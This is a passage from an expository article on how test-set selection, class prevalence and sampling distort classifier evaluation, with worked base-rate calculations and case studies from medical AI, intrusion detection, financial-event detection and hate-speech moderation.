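Medical researchers call the same fault spectrum bias, an idea that goes back to a 1978 article by the physicians David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein. Diseases, and the conditions that resemble them, range from mild to severe. The quickest way to test a new diagnostic method is to compare patients who are plainly ill with volunteers who are plainly healthy, but doctors will use it on people who might be ill. In screening for cancer of the oesophagus, *Liquid Biopsy and Nonendoscopic Biomarkers for Precision Early Detection of Esophageal Cancer* warns that a study of advanced cases and healthy controls does not represent the people a screening programme examines. Similarly, *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* notes that datasets assembled by the makers of software that reads chest X-rays may contain more obvious disease than doctors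 see in clinics.

An AI system that looks for displaced hips in X-rays of children with cerebral palsy scored higher when only more severe displacement counted. Doctors grade displacement by how much of the ball of the joint lies outside the socket. According to a 2026 review of six such studies, *Automated Analysis of Pelvic Radiographs for Hip Dysplasia Screening Using Artificial Intelligence*, the system had an AUROC of 0.95 when 30 per cent or more counted as displaced, 0.97 at 40 per cent and 0.98 at 50. In another of the six studies, the AUROC for fully dislocated hips reached 0.999.

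The difference between 0.95 and 0.98 probably understates how much selecting clear-cut cases could raise measured performance. Raising the cut-off moves a hip with 35 per cent displacement into the normal class, but the hip stays in the sample as a difficult case. A study that excluded every hip between 30 and 50 per cent would remove the difficult cases from both classes.

Discarding ambiguous cases can also hide a shortcut. BEACON, an AI system for hospitals that predicts circulatory failure, partly relies on how recently staff ordered laboratory tests, since doctors test patients they are worried about. The developers suspected this and tested for it with stored records, but found only a minor effect. However, they had labelled moments with no recent blood pressure or lactate reading as "ambiguous" and removed them from both the training and the test data. *A global log for medical AI*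 (2025), which recorded the system's behaviour in live use, found a much larger effect at those moments. As the laboratory results grew old, the risk score fell, which a doctor could mistake for recovery.

Selection can also make a test too hard. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) uses 50 difficult cases chosen to find the limits of AI models, and acknowledges the spectrum bias. A model's score on these cases is a poor estimate of its accuracy on a hospital's routine scans, many of which are easy.

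### Scoring each level of difficulty separately

A single average hides all of this, so the check is to divide the cases by difficulty and score each level:

1. Draw a random sample of the target population and count how many cases each filter removes, including the last one, where labellers give up or disagree.
2. Grade the cases by something other than the classifier's own errors. Public role, the share of political words, the number of labellers who agreed, and the stage of a disease have all served.
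3. For each level, report the score next to the score of always guessing the larger class.
4. Report the share of cases that nobody could label, and the range that this leaves for overall accuracy.
5. Run the classifier on the unlabelled cases anyway and count how many it assigns to a class with high confidence.

The fifth step needs no labels. A hate-speech classifier that confidently flags a large share of the posts on which labellers disagreed will do the same in use, and a moderation team should know that before buying it. A language model's stated confidence can also help with the grading. In Lee and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's macro-F1 was about 0.5 on the texts where it reported the lowest confidence and above 0.8 on those where it reported the highest. This only works if accuracy also rises with confidence in the target population, and checking that requires some labelled cases.

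Developers can reasonably leave a case out of the accuracy figure if it has no right answer, as long as they report how many they left out. If five careful readers split three to two on whether a post is abusive, the majority label is close to a coin toss, and dropping the post seems fairer than scoring the classifier against it. This reason doesn't justify dropping unclear cases of political leaning or disease, where a right answer exists and only the evidence is missing. A survey can identify a mild liberal who never tweets about politics.

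## When the class mix is unlike reality

A test set can include ordinary users, many events and every level of difficulty and still mislead if positives are far more common in it than in the target population. If one post in a hundred is abusive, developers would have to pay people to label about 100,000 random posts to find 1,000 abusive ones, so they often search for likely abuse instead and build a test set in which half the posts are abusive. Precision on such a set can be many times higher than on the general stream, even if the classifier uses no shortcut and every label is right.

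### Precision from prevalence and two rates

Suppose a classifier sorts $N$ items, a share $\pi$ of which are positive. It flags a share TPR (the true-positive rate) of the $\pi N$ positives and a share FPR (the false-positive rate) of the $(1-\pi)N$ negatives. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives the precision, and $N$ cancels:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

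This is Bayes' rule, which here gives the probability that an item is positive once the classifier has flagged it. The rule is easier to use as a ratio:

$$\frac{\text{correct flags}}{\text{false flags}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}$$

On a balanced test of 1,000 posts, a classifier with a true-positive rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.1 flags 450 of the 500 abusive posts and 50 of the 500 harmless ones, so its accuracy and precision are both 90 per cent. In a stream of 10,000 posts of which 1 per cent are abusive, the same classifier flags 90 of the 100 abusive posts and 990 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of its 1,080 flags are correct, a precision of about 8 per cent. Its accuracy is still 90 per cent, but a rule that never flags anything would score 99 per cent. UT Austin's lecture slides *Intrusion Detection* use the same figures for attacks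 on a computer network and conclude that about 92 per cent of the alarms would be false.

### Alarms that nobody believes

The slides repeat an argument that Axelsson (1999) made in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He applied Bayes' rule to programs that search a network's logs for signs of attack. His example is a small site that logs a million records a day and suffers two attacks, each of which leaves traces in ten records, so the prevalence is 2 in 100,000. If a detector caught every attack and raised a false alarm on only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would still be false. If it caught 70 per cent of attacks, 42 per cent of its alarms would be false. If it caught every attack but raised a false alarm on one harmless record in 1,000, only 2 per cent of its alarms would be genuine.

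The base-rate fallacy is the habit of judging a test by its error rates and ignoring how rare the condition is. Axelsson thought the resulting false alarms would teach the person on duty to ignore the alarms. He had no data on security staff, but *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, his journal version from 2000, cites research on operators of power stations and other plants. He concluded that most of them would have lost all faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. Base-rate arithmetic applies to any alert about a rare event, including alerts about AI agents.

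Axelsson also compared his requirement with published tests, in which several detectors had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high. The best detectors that look for known attack patterns came close to meeting it, but he was wary of their results. In a large American military evaluation, the detectors missed many more attacks when the attacks were new, but raised no more false alarms. He suspected that the evaluators had varied the attacks between training and test but not the harmless traffic. If so, the narrow sample of harmless traffic would have understated the false-positive rate, which largely determines precision when attacks are rare.

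### Which scores move with prevalence

The table shows how the classifier with rates of 0.9 and 0.1 performs on four populations. To keep the two area scores simple, the classifier is assumed to give every item one of two scores, high or low.

| Score | Prevalence 50% | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 1% | Prevalence 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| False-positive rate | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
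| Balanced accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy of never flagging | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.009 |
| F1 score | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.018 |
| Average precision | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.076 | 0.008 |

The first four scores compare the classifier's behaviour on positives with its behaviour on negatives, so the number of items in each class doesn't affect them. Precision, F1 and average precision count false positives against true positives, so they fall as negatives become more common.

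Accuracy also depends on prevalence, although the table doesn't show this because its classifier is equally good on both classes. *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* (Grunau and Linn, 2018) gives the example of an exercise test for coronary heart disease with a true-positive rate of 0.60 and a true-negative rate of 0.91. In the original study, 65 per cent of the 350 patients had the disease, and the test had an accuracy of 0.71 and a precision of 0.93. If only 5 per cent of patients have the disease, accuracy rises to 0.89, because the higher true-negative rate counts for more, but precision falls to 0.26. Judged by accuracy alone, the test would seem to work better where the disease is rare.

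A random scorer's average precision is about equal to the prevalence, so it varies widely between test sets. Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026), in *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, list standard test sets in which the share of anomalies runs from 0.19 per cent, in a collection of time series, to 90 per cent, in a common setup for testing on images. Random scoring therefore gets an average precision of about 0.002 on the time series and 0.90 on the images. AUROC has the same chance level on every test set, but in their simulations a single lucky run of random scoring could reach about 0.75, so an estimate from a handful of positives can be far off.

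All of this assumes that the cases within each class stay the same, but the spectrum bias described in the last section can break that assumption. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a review of 23 meta-analyses that found a link between prevalence and at least one of the two rates in about a third of them. The true-negative rate fell by 0.1 to 0.5 points for each additional percentage point of prevalence. Moving such a test to a population with 20 points less disease would raise its true-negative rate by 2 to 10 points, so a developer who used the old rate in the formula would predict too many false alarms. On social media, a developer can instead predict too few, as happened with the hate-speech classifier that reacted to football.

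### One detector on three sets of dates

Huang and colleagues' detector looked for announcements that move the stock market. It took a date and the time an announcement was due, and accepted the date if the price of futures on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, moved sharply over the next two minutes. The researchers could compare the formula with reality because official calendars independently showed which of the accepted dates really had an announcement. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the researchers' counts.

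| Dates searched | Number of dates | Prevalence | Dates accepted | False detections | Precision | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank | 140 | 1.00 | 126 | 0 (0%) | 1.00 | 0.90 | – |
| First Friday of each month, for the jobs report | 200 | 0.82 | 122 | 11 (9.0%) | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| Business days 6 to 16 of each month, for consumer prices | 1,569 | 0.105 | 596 | 487 (81.7%) | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.35 |

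A developer who had checked only the central bank's meetings and the first Fridays would expect a precision of 0.955 on the consumer-price dates, the average of 1.00 and 0.91. The measured precision was 0.183. Huang and colleagues calculated 0.177 by putting the prevalence and true-positive rate of the consumer-price dates into the formula with a false-positive rate of 0.361.

A bug caused the high false-positive rate. The detector compared a two-minute price move with the typical size of a one-second move, ignoring that prices tend to move further in two minutes. The threshold appeared to be ten standard deviations but was actually about 0.9, which ordinary noise exceeds 36 per cent of the time. Huang and colleagues found the bug when they calculated how often the detector should fire on pure noise. In a simulation with 2 per cent prevalence, precision was 0.053 for the faulty detector and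 0.882 for one with the correct scaling and a threshold of three standard deviations.

The Federal Reserve dates could not have exposed the bug, because all of them had announcements and a false alarm was therefore impossible. Adding a few negatives helps little if precision is the only figure reported. At a prevalence of 99 per cent, a classifier with a true-positive rate of 0.9 has a precision of 0.999 if its false-positive rate is 0.1 and 0.990 if it is 0.9. At a prevalence of 1 per cent, those precisions fall to 0.083 and 0.010.

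The first Fridays already showed a high false-positive rate, since the detector accepted 11 of the 36 that had no jobs report. Combining the two rates measured on first Fridays with the prevalence of the consumer-price dates gives a forecast of 0.21, close to the true value of 0.18. With only 36 negatives, the false-positive rate could plausibly be between 0.18 and 0.47, which puts the forecast between 0.14 and 0.31. Even a forecast of 0.31 would have shown that 0.955 was too high to expect. This forecast is a harder test of the formula than the one in the paper, which used a true-positive rate measured on the same dates it was predicting.

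As a rule of thumb, a detector with no false alarms on $n$ negatives may still have a false-positive rate of up to about $3/n$. Suppose a detector has a true-positive rate of 0.9, and its developer wants to promise that at least half of all flags are correct at a prevalence of 1 per cent. The false-positive rate must then be below 0.009, and showing this takes about 330 negatives with no false alarms. Showing Axelsson's rate of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 negatives.

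False detections also distort research that uses the detector's output as data. After quality checks, Huang and colleagues had 308 real events and 473 false ones. They measured the average price move five minutes after an event, in the direction the price later took. It was 2.53 hundredths of a per cent for the official events and 1.65 for the detected ones, so the false events diluted the effect. But when they expressed the early move as a share of the typical move over two hours, the detected events had the larger value, 0.317 against 0.271, because the false events had reduced the two-hour move proportionally more than the early one. Researchers therefore can't assume that false detections only make an estimate too low.

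Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one kind of detector, one financial instrument and one family of announcements, with usable price data mainly from 2013 onwards. The formula holds for any detector, but the size of the gap they measured does not generalize to other detectors.

### The same drop without a bug

Eleven research teams competed to find early neoplasia, abnormal growth that can become cancer, in endoscope images of the oesophagus. In *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026) describe a hidden test set of 3,232 images with neoplasia and 23,176 without, a prevalence of 12 per cent. They expected routine check-ups to produce only about one image with neoplasia for every 100 without, so they also scored each entry on 1,000 resampled test sets with that ratio.

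The winning entry had an AUROC of 0.920 on the full test set. With its threshold set to catch 90 per cent of the neoplasia, its precision was 0.320 on the full set and 0.035 at the realistic ratio, or about 28 false alarms for every real finding. Applying the ratio form of Bayes' rule to the full-set precision and the two prevalences gives 0.033. The full set, with 12 per cent positives, was much closer to the realistic ratio than a balanced set would be, but it still overstated precision ninefold.

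### Recomputing precision for plausible prevalences

A developer can do the same for any classifier without new labels. The threshold has to stay fixed because changing it would change both error rates. The table applies the formula to the classifier from the first section, which flagged 80 of 100 abusive posts and 90 of 900 harmless ones at a threshold of 0.5. At a threshold of 0.75, it flagged 50 of the abusive posts and 10 of the harmless ones.

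| Prevalence | Precision at threshold 0.5 | Precision at threshold 0.75 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| 10% (as tested) | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| 3% | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| 0.1% | 0.008 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

If the developer knows only that prevalence is between 1 and 3 per cent, they can claim only that the lower threshold's precision is between 7 and 20 per cent. To narrow that range, they need to estimate the prevalence. The higher threshold looks much better at 1 per cent prevalence, with a precision of 0.31, but recall drops from 0.8 to 0.5, and its false-positive rate is based on only ten posts. Because of chance variation in that count, the true precision could be anywhere from about 0.20 to 0.46.

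The last column uses a method from Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*. They choose a reference prevalence $\pi_0$ and count each false positive as more or less than one, so that precision takes the value it would have at that prevalence:

$$\text{precision}_c = \frac{\text{TP}}{\text{TP} + \dfrac{\pi(1-\pi_0)}{\pi_0(1-\pi)}\,\text{FP}}$$

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives in the test set, and $\pi$ is the prevalence there. For the 1,000 posts, lowering the prevalence from 10 to 1 per cent makes each false positive count as 11. Calculating this precision at every threshold and averaging as usual gives the calibrated average precision. An older method discarded positives at random until the test set had the right mix, repeated this many times and averaged the results. Siblini and colleagues compared the two methods on credit-card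 transactions with 0.17 per cent fraud and got nearly the same values. The calibrated version doesn't need repeated sampling.

The choice of $\pi_0$ depends on the purpose. Before a classifier goes into use, they recommend the lowest prevalence the developer expects, which gives the worst case. For monitoring it afterwards, they recommend the historical average, so that a change in the score reflects a change in the classifier or the cases rather than a short-term rise in fraud. A convenient value such as 0.5 is risky. On four datasets with under 1 per cent positives, average precision calibrated to 0.5 ranked models more like AUROC than like ordinary average precision, so it could fail to pick the model that does best at the real prevalence.

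### Is average precision the better score for rare classes?

Many researchers prefer average precision to AUROC when positives are rare. AUROC divides false positives by the number of negatives, so even a large number of false positives may barely change it. The classifier with 8 per cent precision has an AUROC of 0.90.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the general preference. They rewrite the two scores so that they differ in one term. If $t$ is the score of a randomly chosen positive, and $q(t)$ is the share of all items that score above $t$, then

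$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[\text{FPR}(t)\big], \qquad \text{AP} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{q(t)}\right]$$

where AP is average precision. Dividing by $q(t)$ gives more weight to mistakes near the top of the ranking. Suppose the classifier ranks 1,000 posts, 100 of them abusive, and puts a harmless post first and an abusive one second. Swapping them raises average precision by 0.005. Swapping a similar pair at ranks 500 and 501 raises it by at most 0.000004. AUROC rises by 1/90,000 either way.

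So the choice depends on which mistakes matter, not on how rare the positives are. McDermott and colleagues recommend average precision when false alarms are expensive and only the top-ranked cases will be followed up, as when chemists pick a few molecules for trials. They recommend AUROC for comparing models with no particular use in mind, and for cancer screening, where the worst error is ranking a patient too low to be noticed. They also show that choosing models by average precision can favour groups in which positives are more common. In a simulation with groups at 5 and 1 per cent prevalence, it improved the ranking within the 5 per cent group and, in one version, worsened it within the 1 per cent group. On four real datasets, the effect was mixed where the groups had similar prevalence and grew with the difference in prevalence.

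A search of more than 1.5 million papers found 424 that call average precision the better score for imbalanced classes. Of these, 167 gave no citation, and 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim.

*Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), on finding a rare heart condition, still selects models by average precision, though it also reports AUROC. Its reason is that a screening tool works at the top of the ranked list. McDermott and colleagues ask for this kind of reason, based on how the model will be used, but they would expect a screening tool to need a low threshold.

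McDermott and colleagues are right that the rarity of positives doesn't by itself determine whether to use the area under the ROC curve or the precision-recall curve, but their argument is mainly about choosing between models. A moderation team or a clinic also needs to know how many flags will be wrong, and neither area gives that number. Jaspers and colleagues ranked the entries in their competition by precision at 90 per cent recall, at the prevalence they expected in practice. Average precision at the same prevalence would have put a different team first.

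## Measuring on a random sample of the general stream

The formula in the last section gives the precision at a new prevalence only if the classifier's true-positive and false-positive rates stay the same outside the test set. The most direct way to check this is to draw a random sample of the general stream, have people label it, score the classifier on it, and compare the result with its benchmark score.

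### One day of Twitter

Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this for hate speech in *HateDay*. They started from an archive of all 375 million tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022 and removed retweets. They then drew 20,000 tweets at random for each of eight languages and each of four countries where English is the main language on Twitter, 240,000 in all. Three people labelled each tweet, and the majority decided. A tweet was hateful if it attacked or threatened someone because of a group they belong to, and offensive if it was insulting or profane without doing that. The labellers had practised until their agreement reached a set level, and all three agreed on 93.4 per cent of the tweets. On average, 0.7 per cent of tweets were hateful.

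The researchers then tested the most downloaded open hate-speech classifiers for each language, as of August 2024. They also tested two small language models and Google's Perspective API, a widely used service that scores text for abuse. Average precision was 9.4 per cent on the random tweets, 40 per cent on academic hate-speech datasets, and 87.2 per cent on functional tests, which are short sentences written to test known difficulties.

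The table shows the Perspective API's results for the seven samples whose prevalence the paper states. The ranges are 95 per cent intervals.

| Sample | Hateful tweets | Average precision, academic datasets | Average precision, random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1.7% | 61.9% | 42.9% ± 5.8 |
| German | 1.0% | 53.6% | 18.8% ± 4.4 |
| United States | 0.5% | 52.9% or 58.9% | 12.3% ± 3.4 |
| English | 0.4% | 52.9% or 58.9% | 10.1% ± 3.5 |
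| Indonesian | 0.3% | 65.5% | 11.1% ± 5.9 |
| Nigeria | 0.3% | 44.1% | 8.6% ± 6.5 |
| Kenya | 0.2% | 31.6% | 9.1% ± 6.1 |

The paper gives two different figures for the English academic datasets, which it also uses for the United States. The Kenyan interval is wide because only 31 of the 20,000 Kenyan tweets were hateful.

### The same classifiers on three kinds of sample

Some of the same researchers had already tried this on Nigerian Twitter in *NaijaHate* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024), which scored classifiers on three test sets. The first was a holdout set, a random split of labelled tweets that the researchers had found with hate-related keywords or by labelling the tweets an early model scored highest. The second pooled about 200 high-scoring tweets from each of ten models. The third was a random sample of 30,000 tweets, of which 49 were hateful. Across the models,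 average precision was 73.8 per cent on the holdout set, 81.9 per cent on the pooled set and 20.9 per cent on the random sample.

| Classifier | Holdout | Pooled | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTweet, fine-tuned on the Nigerian labels | 83.6% | 88.5% | 34.0% |
| NaijaXLM-T, pretrained on Nigerian tweets, same labels | 83.4% | 89.3% | 33.7% |
| HateBERT, pretrained on abusive posts, same labels | 67.8% | 78.6% | 7.6% |
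| XLM-T, fine-tuned on American posts | 84.2% (American posts) | 51.8% | 0.6% |
| Perspective API | – | 60.2% | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5, prompted without examples | – | 60.3% | 3.1% |

The classifier trained on American posts gave very high hate scores to a common Hausa greeting, because one of its words is spelled like an American slur.

A classifier should score about the same on two random samples of the same population, and the two papers make it possible to test this. Tonneau and colleagues ran a published version of the Nigerian classifier on HateDay's own Nigerian tweets. Its average precision was 30.9 per cent, close to the 33.7 per cent on the earlier random sample and far below the 83.4 per cent on the holdout set. The test favoured a close match because HateDay's labelling guidelines were partly based on the Nigerian ones.

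### How much of the drop comes from prevalence

A random scorer's average precision roughly equals the prevalence, so the chance level is about 0.7 per cent on HateDay and about 31 per cent on English academic datasets. Some of the drop in average precision would therefore happen even if the random tweets were as easy to classify as the benchmark posts.

*NaijaHate* reports enough detail for a rough estimate of how much of the drop in average precision comes from prevalence. The 1 per cent of random tweets with the highest scores contained 60 per cent of the hateful ones, and the top 10 per cent contained 76 per cent. At a prevalence of 0.16 per cent, this implies false-positive rates of 0.9 and 9.9 per cent. In the holdout set, where about 28 per cent of tweets were hateful, the same rates would give a precision of 96 per cent at the first threshold and 75 per cent at the second. Interpolating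 between these points, and assuming that the classifier ranks the remaining 24 per cent of hateful tweets no better than chance, gives an average precision of about 81 per cent, compared with the measured 83.4. Prevalence alone can therefore account for nearly the whole drop from 83 to 34, although the estimate rests on 49 hateful tweets.

For most of HateDay's languages and countries, the top 1 per cent of tweets contained 20 to 40 per cent of the hate and the top 10 per cent contained 70 to 90 per cent. By the same calculation, even the low ends of those ranges would give an average precision of about 70 per cent at a prevalence of 31 per cent, compared with the Perspective API's 53 or 59 on the English academic datasets. Random tweets are therefore probably easier to classify individually than the posts in academic datasets. Many collectors of those datasets searched for slurs, so their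 harmless posts contain slurs too, while most random tweets look nothing like hate speech.

### Which posts cause the errors

Prevalence doesn't explain the whole drop, because it affects all classifiers on a test set alike and the ranking of classifiers also changed. On Spanish academic datasets, an open classifier had an average precision of 72.6 per cent and the Perspective API 50.9. On random Spanish tweets, the open classifier scored 8.2 and the API 34.1. The order also reversed in Indonesian, where an open classifier scored 90.2 and the API 65.5 on academic datasets, but 3.5 and 11.1 on random tweets. The academic test sets combine existing datasets, and the open classifiers had probably trained on some of them.

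Tonneau and colleagues also found that, on average, 32.3 per cent of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample were offensive but not hateful. Offensive tweets outnumber hateful ones by ratios ranging from 2.5 to 1 in French to 19 to 1 in Portuguese, so a classifier that confuses the two makes many more false alarms on the general stream than on a benchmark with similar numbers of each. Other false alarms were tweets that quoted hate speech to criticise it, and replies that were impossible to judge without the conversation.

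In 10 of the 12 samples, the hateful tweets that classifiers missed were disproportionately about politics. Political groups are among the most common targets on Twitter, but few academic datasets cover them. Average precision was higher where the targets in academic datasets matched those in the random tweets (a correlation of 0.76), but it had no significant relationship with the number of labelled academic posts. With only 12 samples, the correlation is suggestive at best, but it can help in choosing what training data to collect next, which a single overall score cannot.

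### Newer models on the same day's tweets

HateDay tested models chosen in August 2024. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) extended the labelling to 540,000 tweets from the same day. It used a stricter definition based on Twitter's own policy, which does not list political groups, and only 0.29 per cent of tweets were hateful on average. The best-scoring model for each language had an average precision between 2 per cent (Turkish) and 31 per cent (French), with a mean of 15 per cent. The Perspective API was the best in every sample except the American one.

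They also prompted GPT-5.1, a language model from OpenAI, to answer yes or no on whether each tweet was hateful. It found most of the hateful tweets, but with very low precision. This probably understates what language models can do. The prompt told the model to count subtle or implicit negativity towards a group as hateful, while the labellers looked for direct attacks and incitement, so some of its false alarms may come from following instructions. The researchers also tried only one prompt, without examples, and stronger models have been released since.

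The scoring models ranked tweets well. Half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2 per cent of scores, so people can find many of them by reading the highest-scoring tweets first. The share of all tweets they must read is the recall they want times the prevalence, divided by the precision at that recall. In HateDay, catching more than 80 per cent of hateful tweets would require reading at least 10 per cent of a day's tweets, which is 19,300 tweets for Kenya and 5.1 million for English.

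The 2026 paper simulated this kind of review, ranking tweets by a combination of hate score and early engagement (likes, replies and shares in the first ten minutes). With Twitter's reported staffing, moderators would have prevented 24.5 per cent of engagement with hateful tweets. Preventing 80 per cent of that engagement in all eight languages would take 21,665 moderator positions if three people read each tweet at 100 tweets an hour per person, or 3,611 if one person read each tweet at 200 an hour. Forecasts like these need a random sample, because a benchmark doesn't show how many harmless posts would take up moderators' time.

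### How many labels a rare class needs

Only the positives in a sample provide evidence about recall. If a sample of $n$ posts has prevalence $\pi$, it contains about $n\pi$ positives, and the 95 per cent interval around a recall of $R$ extends about

$$h = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{R(1-R)}{n\pi}}$$

either way. At a prevalence of 0.7 per cent, 20,000 labelled posts yield about 140 positives, and a measured recall of 50 per cent is uncertain by about 8 points either way. With the 49 positives in the Nigerian sample, the uncertainty is 14 points.

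| Prevalence | Posts to label for a recall of 50%, within 10 points | Within 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (HateDay, India) | 5,600 | 22,600 |
| 0.7% (HateDay, average) | 13,700 | 54,900 |
| 0.29% (stricter definition, average) | 33,100 | 132,400 |
| 0.16% (Nigerian sample) | 60,000 | 240,000 |

Three people usually label each post. If each person labels 100 posts an hour, labelling 20,000 posts takes 600 person-hours, nearly all of it spent on harmless posts.

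### Labelling more posts where scores are high

A developer can get more positives from the same budget by sampling high-scoring posts more heavily and correcting for this afterwards. If post $i$ had a known probability $p_i$ of entering the sample, it stands for $1/p_i$ posts in the stream. Let $y_i$ be 1 if the labellers call the post hateful and $f_i$ be 1 if the classifier flags it, with both 0 otherwise. Summing over the labelled posts,

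$$\text{recall} \approx \frac{\sum_i f_i\, y_i / p_i}{\sum_i y_i / p_i}, \qquad \text{precision} \approx \frac{\sum_i f_i\, y_i / p_i}{\sum_i f_i / p_i}$$

This is inverse-probability weighting. In an invented example, a stream contains a million posts, 7,000 of them hateful, and a classifier flags the top 2 per cent. The developer has a budget of 20,000 posts.

| Score band | Posts | Labelled | Probability | Weight | Hateful posts found | Estimated hateful posts |
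|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 2% (flagged) | 20,000 | 5,000 | 0.25 | 4 | 875 | 3,500 |
| Next 13% | 130,000 | 6,500 | 0.05 | 20 | 130 | 2,600 |
| Bottom 85% | 850,000 | 8,500 | 0.01 | 100 | 9 | 900 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | | | 1,014 | 7,000 |

The estimated recall is 3,500 / 7,000, or 50 per cent. Without the weights it would be 875 / 1,014, or 86 per cent, which is inflated because the developer deliberately skewed the sample. The weighted estimate is uncertain by about 5.4 points either way, compared with 8 for a simple random sample of the same size. A simple random sample would need about 47,000 labels to match the weighted estimate. The uncertainty in precision falls more, from about 3.7 points either way to about 1.

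The estimate of recall improves only modestly because each of the nine hateful posts in the bottom band has a weight of 100, and chance variation in the number of such posts causes about 60 per cent of the remaining variance. Moving labels from the bottom band to the top one would produce more positives but a worse estimate of recall. The weights also make the sample less efficient for questions unrelated to the score. For example, the 20,000 labels would estimate the share of posts written in French only as precisely as about 11,400 random labels.

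*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that has run daily at Pinterest for over a year. It estimates the share of views that go to content breaking a given rule. Each item's chance of selection is proportional to its number of views times its risk score plus a small constant. The constant gives every item viewed that day some chance of selection, even if its score is close to zero. The score only guides the sampling. A language model labels the sampled items, and the team checks its labels against those of human experts.

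The method's savings depend on the scores and on how rare the errors are. A simulation in *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) took 60 cases from each of ten score bands and weighted them. The spread of the recall estimate fell from 0.034 under random sampling to 0.014, while the spread for precision fell only from 0.045 to 0.036.

*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) estimates a classifier's overall error rate by combining fixed bands with score-based sampling inside each band. On handwritten digits, where the classifier was wrong in 1 per cent of cases, the estimate from 100 labels chosen this way had about a ninth of the mean squared error of one from 100 random labels. On credit defaults, where it was wrong in 19 per cent of cases, the estimate from 500 labels had about 70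 per cent of the error of one from a random sample. On a small breast-cancer dataset, sampling by score alone did slightly worse than random sampling because the scores predicted errors poorly, but adding the bands made it better than random. The method therefore doesn't need accurate scores, though very misleading ones can make it worse than simple random sampling.

### Why unflagged posts need labels too

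Labelling only flagged posts takes little work and measures precision, but it gives no information about recall, because every post the classifier missed is unflagged. In the example above, a developer who skipped the bottom band would estimate recall at 3,500 / 6,100, or 57 per cent.

Checking only the posts that a moderation service has labelled can make the service look accurate even when it misses most harmful content. The social network Bluesky publishes the labels that its moderation service puts on posts, such as "porn", "rude" or "threat". In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) judged 1,000 labelled posts and 1,000 random posts from the network's public stream. They agreed with the service on 83.7 per cent of the labelled posts. In the random sample, they found 4.5 times as much harmful content as the service had, so the service's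 recall was 22.2 per cent.

Weighting can't correct for posts that had no chance of selection. The 2026 study by Tonneau and colleagues drew a second sample with probability proportional to early engagement, to study the tweets people see. But 66.9 per cent of hateful tweets had no likes, replies or shares in their first ten minutes, so none of them could enter that sample. Their weight, $1/p_i$, is undefined because their selection probability $p_i$ is zero. To describe all hateful tweets, the researchers had to use the simple random sample.

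### Pooling

Researchers who build test collections for search engines have a similar problem, since only a tiny share of documents is relevant to any query. For nearly 30 years they have used pooling, in which several different systems each nominate their highest-ranked documents and people judge only the nominated ones. Rahman, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2021), in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, applied it to hate speech in four steps:

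1. Collect a large random set of tweets, without keywords.
2. Train five kinds of model on each of five existing hate-speech datasets.
3. Keep every tweet that at least one model scores above a threshold.
4. Draw a random sample of those tweets, up to the labelling budget, and label it.

Of the 4,999 tweets in their final set, 14.1 per cent were hateful, far more than in a random sample. The set also covered a wider range of hate than the best earlier dataset (relative coverage of 14.6 against 10.4 per cent), and several published classifiers did much worse on it than on their original data. Existing datasets still affect which tweets enter the pool, because a kind of hate that none of the models had learned to recognise is unlikely to pass the threshold.

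Pooling works well for finding varied positives and comparing classifiers on the same cases, but it gives a poor estimate of performance on the general stream. In *NaijaHate*, 50 per cent of the pooled tweets were hateful, and average precision was about four times as high on them as on random tweets. A developer can combine pooling with random sampling by treating the pool as the top band in the weighting scheme and drawing a random sample from everything outside it.

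### When labellers make mistakes

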